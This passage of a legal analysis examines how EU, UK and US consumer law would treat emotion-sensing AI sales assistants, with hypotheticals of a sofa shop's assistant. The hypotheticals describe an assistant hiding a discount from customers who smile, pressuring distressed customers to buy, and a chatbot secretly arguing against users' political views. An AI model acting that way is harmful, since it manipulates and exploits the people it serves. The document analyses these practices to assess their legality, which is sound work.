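An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A shop has no obvious power over someone browsing sofas at home, so it matters whether knowing the customer's mood can give the shop that power.

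A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive is still unfair if it meets two conditions. First, it falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that a trader acting honestly and in good faith would show. Second, it materially distorts the consumer's behaviour, or is likely to. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to make a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have made.

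Transactional decisions include more than purchases. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2013 that deciding to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service does too. An assistant that detects boredom and changes the subject to keep the customer in the chat would therefore influence a transactional decision, even if the customer never bought anything.

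### The average consumer after Compass Banca

Courts judge most practices by their likely effect on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (Lewis Silkin, 2024). If this consumer always reasoned calmly, a seller who exploited moods or mental shortcuts could argue that the consumer would have resisted.

The Court of Justice dealt with this argument in its Compass Banca judgment of 14 November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered customers personal loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. Recent ECL (2024), a consumer law blog, reports that customers signed the two contracts without a cooling-off period between them, although the bank maintained that it had told them the loan did not depend on the insurance. Italy's consumer authority asked for a seven-day gap, and when the bank did not comply, it found the practice aggressive.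 The authority was concerned about framing, where people's preferences tend to change with how their options are presented.

The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But a risk of bias does not necessarily amount to material distortion, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment. Selling a loan and insurance together was therefore not automatically aggressive. If an authority established that the practice was unfair, it could order a reasonable pause between the two signatures. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a "cautious update" of the average consumer.

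A regulator can use psychological research against an emotion-sensing seller, but a general finding that sad people spend more would not be enough. The regulator would need evidence that this seller's use of sadness was likely to change consumers' decisions.

The average consumer is also a poor model for the person a sensing loop targets. LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies 'average consumer', information duties, aggressive or misleading practices* (2024) describes the average consumer as a notional, typical person who serves as an objective yardstick. The sofa assistant, however, picks its message for one customer at one moment. A remark about how lonely an empty living room can feel might not sway the typical shopper but might sway someone whose partner has just left.

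### Vulnerable consumers and the Commission's guidance

Article 5(3) of the Directive partly solves this problem. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the court assesses the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the Article does not list heartbreak as a cause.

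The Commission took a broader view in its 2021 guidance on the Directive, though that guidance does not bind courts. The Commission said that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, and suggested that a court could judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it targeted. It also said that a trader who uses information about consumers' vulnerabilities may be exercising undue influence. One example is a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, then targets them with emotional advertisements at that moment.

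That example is close to a sensing loop, although the trader could have learned the teenager's mood from posts rather than a camera. It also fills the gap in the definition of undue influence, because it treats knowledge of someone's weakness as a source of power. But a regulator relying on it would face difficulty if a court preferred the shorter list in the Directive itself, which it could.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

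On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. As of early December, the proposal still needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

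The proposal would extend the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(3) to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Bereavement would probably qualify, but a bad day at work might not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that exhaustion, loneliness and emotional distress can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them. Emotion sensors are good at detecting these everyday states, many of which may fall below the proposed threshold.

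The Commission considered emotional targeting from the start. Its consultation covered advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or "negative mental states" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The impact assessment's preferred option included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but the proposal's article on advertising, Article 12, does not contain this ban (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog).

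Article 12 would instead ban advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses special categories of data, such as health data. Emotion scores usually fall outside these categories, so an advertiser could still target adults who look sad without breaching Article 12. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) complains that the proposal is too lenient on personalised advertising.

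Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. An unreliable sensor could help a trader avoid the ban. If only 27% of its alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of the hesitating customer, a single alert does not give the trader reasonable certainty that the consumer is vulnerable.

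Two broader rules might still apply to an emotion-sensing assistant. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be unfair, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. The general prohibition would probably matter more than the list for an emotion-sensing assistant, because software that tests its messages on customers can find tricks that nobody has listed.

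The Commission's other recent proposal, the KIDS Act, deals with emotion more directly but only for minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that it would require AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This rule might not cover a single sales pitch timed to a teenager's mood, because such a pitch would not necessarily create a dependency.

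### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's emotion recognition rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a seller targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers whether the practice is likely to mislead a reasonable member of that group. This resembles the EU's approach to vulnerable consumers, but the FTC's test has no closed list of vulnerabilities.

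A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to many people can be substantial. Emotional harm alone usually isn't enough, so the FTC would normally look for lost money.

In May 2023 the FTC's three commissioners unanimously adopted a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to biometric information. *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* (2023) quotes the statement's broad definition of the term, which covers recordings of the "physical, biological or behavioral traits" of an identifiable person's body. The FTC warned companies not to collect such data secretly or make unproven claims about their technology's accuracy. It also mentioned software that claims to determine someone's personality or demeanour, which is close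 to emotion recognition.

In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security. The case concerned identification rather than emotion sensing, but it shows that the FTC can treat careless reliance on inaccurate face software as unfair.

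The FTC's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* does not have the force of law; as the law firm Steptoe points out, no FTC policy statement does. It was still on the FTC's website in January 2026, and there is no sign that the agency has formally withdrawn it since. But the three commissioners who voted for it, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, are now listed as former commissioners.

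FTC leaders said in 2025 that they had moved away from novel theories under Section 5, according to Mondaq. In September 2026 the agency rescinded its policy statement on health apps, calling it "obsolete", as MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026) reports. Section 5 would remain in force even if the FTC also rescinded its biometric policy statement. The agency could still pursue a shop that lied about its camera, but it seems unlikely for now to bring a case based purely on the unfairness of reading emotions.

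### Whether Illinois's biometric law covers emotions

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to inform people and obtain a written release before collecting a biometric identifier. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

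The Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It does not mention emotions, but software that maps landmarks such as the corners of the mouth arguably scans face geometry, whatever it infers from them. Heart rate, pupil size and tone of voice fit the definition less well.

Courts have disagreed about whether the Act applies only to scans that can identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act does not cover face data that cannot identify a person. Earlier that year, a federal court in Illinois allowed job applicants to pursue a claim against HireVue, whose software had analysed their faces in video interviews. The court did not decide whether HireVue had broken the law.

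The design of the sofa assistant could therefore determine whether an Illinois customer has a claim. A traditional classifier that measures facial landmarks carries more legal risk than a multimodal model that receives a webcam image and returns the word "doubtful". Lawyers would have to argue about whether anything inside the multimodal model counts as a scan of face geometry. In either case, the violation would be the missing consent, so a customer wouldn't have to prove that the software influenced their purchase.

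### The UK's rules and what people there fear

The UK kept the Directive's approach after leaving the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has contained the UK's rules on unfair commercial practices since April 2025. It covers misleading actions and omissions, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence, which generally count as unfair if they are likely to make the average consumer take a different transactional decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company broke these rules, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

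The Act defines vulnerability more broadly than the Directive:

| Rules | What can make a consumer vulnerable |
|---|---|
| EU Directive, in force | Mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair judgement |
| UK's 2024 Act | Age, physical or mental health, credulity or the person's circumstances |
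| US Section 5 | No fixed list |

Under the UK wording, a customer whose partner has just left could count as vulnerable because of their circumstances. A regulator would still have to show that the shop could reasonably have foreseen the effect on people in that position.

The UK has no law that specifically addresses emotion recognition, according to *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a study by researchers at four British universities. The researchers wanted to know whether the public worries about being manipulated by such technology. Few people have thought about this, so the study began with ten focus groups, totalling 46 people, and used fictional scenarios to show how emotion profiling might work in homes, transport, workplaces, toys and social media.

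Participants worried about manipulation mainly on social media and through "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's face and words. In both cases, they feared that profiling would covertly exploit weaknesses. They connected emotion profiling on social media with deepfakes, false information and conspiracy theories, and also feared damage to people's capacity for rational thought.

The researchers then surveyed a demographically representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK. They described ten uses of emotional AI, two of which raised the possibility of manipulation. To avoid frightening people into an answer, they offered positive as well as negative statements. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and emotoys.

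The survey measured fear of manipulation, so it isn't evidence that the technology manipulates anyone. It could still help in a consumer case, because a regulator could more easily argue that a seller's emotional profiling is material information if most people would want to know about it. But neither of the two manipulation scenarios involved a sales assistant, so the regulator would need a survey about shopping.

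### An assistant that discloses its sensing and explains the sofa

Suppose the furniture shop tells customers that its assistant uses the webcam to detect confusion. When a customer looks puzzled by the delivery terms, the assistant explains them more simply. It never changes the price or invents a deadline.

A shop that uses emotion sensing to give customers a clearer explanation would probably be acting lawfully under the consumer rules of the EU, the UK and the US. The EU test forbids practices that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and a clearer explanation helps them make one. In the US, the shop has hidden nothing material, and the explanation causes no injury.

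The shop could still get into trouble over its claims about the technology. If it advertised that the assistant "knows how you feel", a regulator could ask for evidence. Showing that the assistant's readings closely match observers' labels would not support the claim. A more modest notice that the assistant "looks for signs of confusion" would be easier to defend.

### A discount hidden from eager buyers

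A shop that hides its emotion sensing has more to justify than one that discloses it. Suppose the shop's assistant offers €60 off a €600 sofa to customers who look doubtful. One customer smiles as soon as she sees the sofa, so the assistant doesn't mention the discount and she pays the full price.

EU law does not treat personalised prices as unfair in themselves, but since May 2022 the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers when a price was personalised through automated decision-making. The shop would have a weak argument that €600 is its normal price and that it personalised only the discount, because the software decides which of the two prices to charge each customer. The shop wouldn't have to disclose in the notice that it charged the customer €60 more because they smiled.

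Her claim of a misleading omission is also strong. Price is central to any purchase, and a customer who knew a lower price was available would probably ask for it. But a court might not accept that she lost €60, because if the shop had been forced to disclose the scheme, it might have given the discount to everyone or to nobody.

In the US, the case depends more on what the assistant says. If it tells her that $600 is the best price it can offer, it has made a false statement about something material. If it says nothing, the FTC would have to argue that the silence misled her or that the scheme was unfair. The shop could reply that she was free to compare prices elsewhere and that hesitant customers benefited from discounts. The FTC could add up the losses of all the eager customers, but it would have to weigh them against those discounts.

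Some states go further, including New York, where a law that took effect in November 2025 requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a consumer's personal data to set the price. Both this law and the EU's duty apply whether or not the seller read the customer's mood accurately. The UK left the EU before that duty took effect, and the 2024 Act contains no matching rule, so a British customer would rely on the general law of misleading omissions.

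### Pressure on a distressed customer

Now suppose the software reports that a customer is distressed, and the assistant responds by pressing them to buy. It tells them that they deserve something nice after everything they have been through, and that they should order tonight before they change their mind. Every statement could be true, so the best legal argument in the EU is that the practice is aggressive rather than misleading.

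Under Article 9(c) of the Directive, a court deciding whether a practice is aggressive must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and whether the trader was aware of it. A distress score in the shop's logs would be good evidence that the trader was aware. Proving that the misfortune was serious enough is harder, because the score doesn't show whether the distress came from a bereavement or something minor.

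A shop might also build a system that stores no such score. If a model learned from sales alone to push harder when a voice trembled, the shop could say it never knew the customer was distressed. A regulator could then rely on the general test, which does not require awareness, and argue that a careful trader would have checked which customers its software was pressing and how. The shop could reply that professional diligence is a vague standard for such a new technology, and that there is no settled practice yet for a careful trader to follow.

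The FTC would probably treat emotion-sensing sales as a question of unfairness. Its 1980 policy statement on unfairness lists undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients, among the practices that people can't reasonably avoid. Selling an ordinary sofa to an unhappy person is a much weaker case, since the product works and the customer may enjoy it.

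Cancellation rights reduce the harm by letting customers who felt pressured change their minds. EU and UK consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The right does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications, which could include a sofa in a fabric they chose. The US has no general federal right to cancel online purchases, though a shop with free returns could argue that customers can avoid any loss.

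### Proving an effect on someone's decision

The EU and US tests both cover practices that are likely to affect consumers. A regulator therefore often doesn't need to show what a particular customer would have done if the assistant had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. It can use an experiment or the shop's own records to show a likely effect on a group.

Suppose 9% of distressed customers buy when the assistant treats them normally and 12% buy when it pressures them. If the groups are otherwise alike, the pressure caused at least a quarter of the pressured group's purchases, since $(12-9)/12 = 25\%$. A regulator would need about 1,600 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A large retailer may already have run such a test to improve its sales, and its records could then provide the evidence. If the retailer pressures every distressed customer,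 the regulator has no comparison group and would have to run its own experiment.

An individual customer seeking compensation has a harder task. Many courts require a claimant to show that the pressure more likely than not caused the purchase. If pressure caused only a quarter of purchases, the statistics alone suggest that this customer would probably have bought anyway. The statistics support the claim only if pressure at least doubles the purchase rate. In the shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative assistant roughly doubled the rate of harmful choices, so even that large effect is close to the threshold.

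The customer could add evidence about themselves, such as a message saying they only wanted to look. UK law is more generous to consumers on some claims. Older regulations, which remained in place when the 2024 Act took effect, let a consumer seek a refund or discount if a misleading action or aggressive practice was a significant factor in their decision, even if it was not the deciding one. But those rights do not cover misleading omissions, so they would not help the eager buyer if the assistant had just kept quiet.

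A claimant who complains of pressure only has to show that the pressure changed their decision, so a court would not need a comparison with sham signals. Even if the camera did not make the pitch stronger, it can still be important evidence because it shows what the shop knew.

If the complaint is that the shop hid its sensing, the customer should be compared with one who was told. The shop might cite the heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which people's opinions moved about as far after they learned of the sensors as before, as evidence that disclosure might not have changed anything. But that study was small and measured opinions about social issues. A customer who learns that smiling cost them €60 has a much more practical reason to walk away.

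### Political persuasion

These consumer rules would not normally apply to an assistant that tries to win votes. Changing someone's opinion about immigration does not promote or sell a product, so it isn't a commercial practice, even if the same software also sells products. Most of the large persuasion experiments concerned political issues, so the best evidence of AI's power to persuade comes mainly from a kind of persuasion that consumer law doesn't cover.

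The EU regulates the transparency and targeting of political advertising separately, under Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025. It covers messages by or for a political actor, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law, normally when someone pays for them or produces them as part of a campaign. The organisation behind the message must label it as political advertising and identify its sponsor.

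The regulation sets stricter conditions for online targeting that uses personal data. The advertiser must collect the data from the person concerned and get their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. It may not profile people using special categories of data, which include political opinions. The regulation defines targeting broadly enough to include tailoring a message to one person, so these conditions could cover a party's chatbot that changes its argument when a voter frowns.

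Consent may not be enough to make such a chatbot lawful. If the software records that a voter smiled at a promise to cut immigration, the record suggests what the voter thinks about immigration, so a regulator could treat it as data about political opinions. In that case, the party could not use it for profiling even if the voter had agreed to the camera.

An ordinary assistant with a political slant is harder to classify. In the eight-week experiment described earlier, a chatbot for everyday use secretly argued against people's views on universal basic income. If a company released such an assistant with no sponsor or campaign behind it, a regulator would have to show that the company designed the messages to influence a vote or a law, not just users' opinions.
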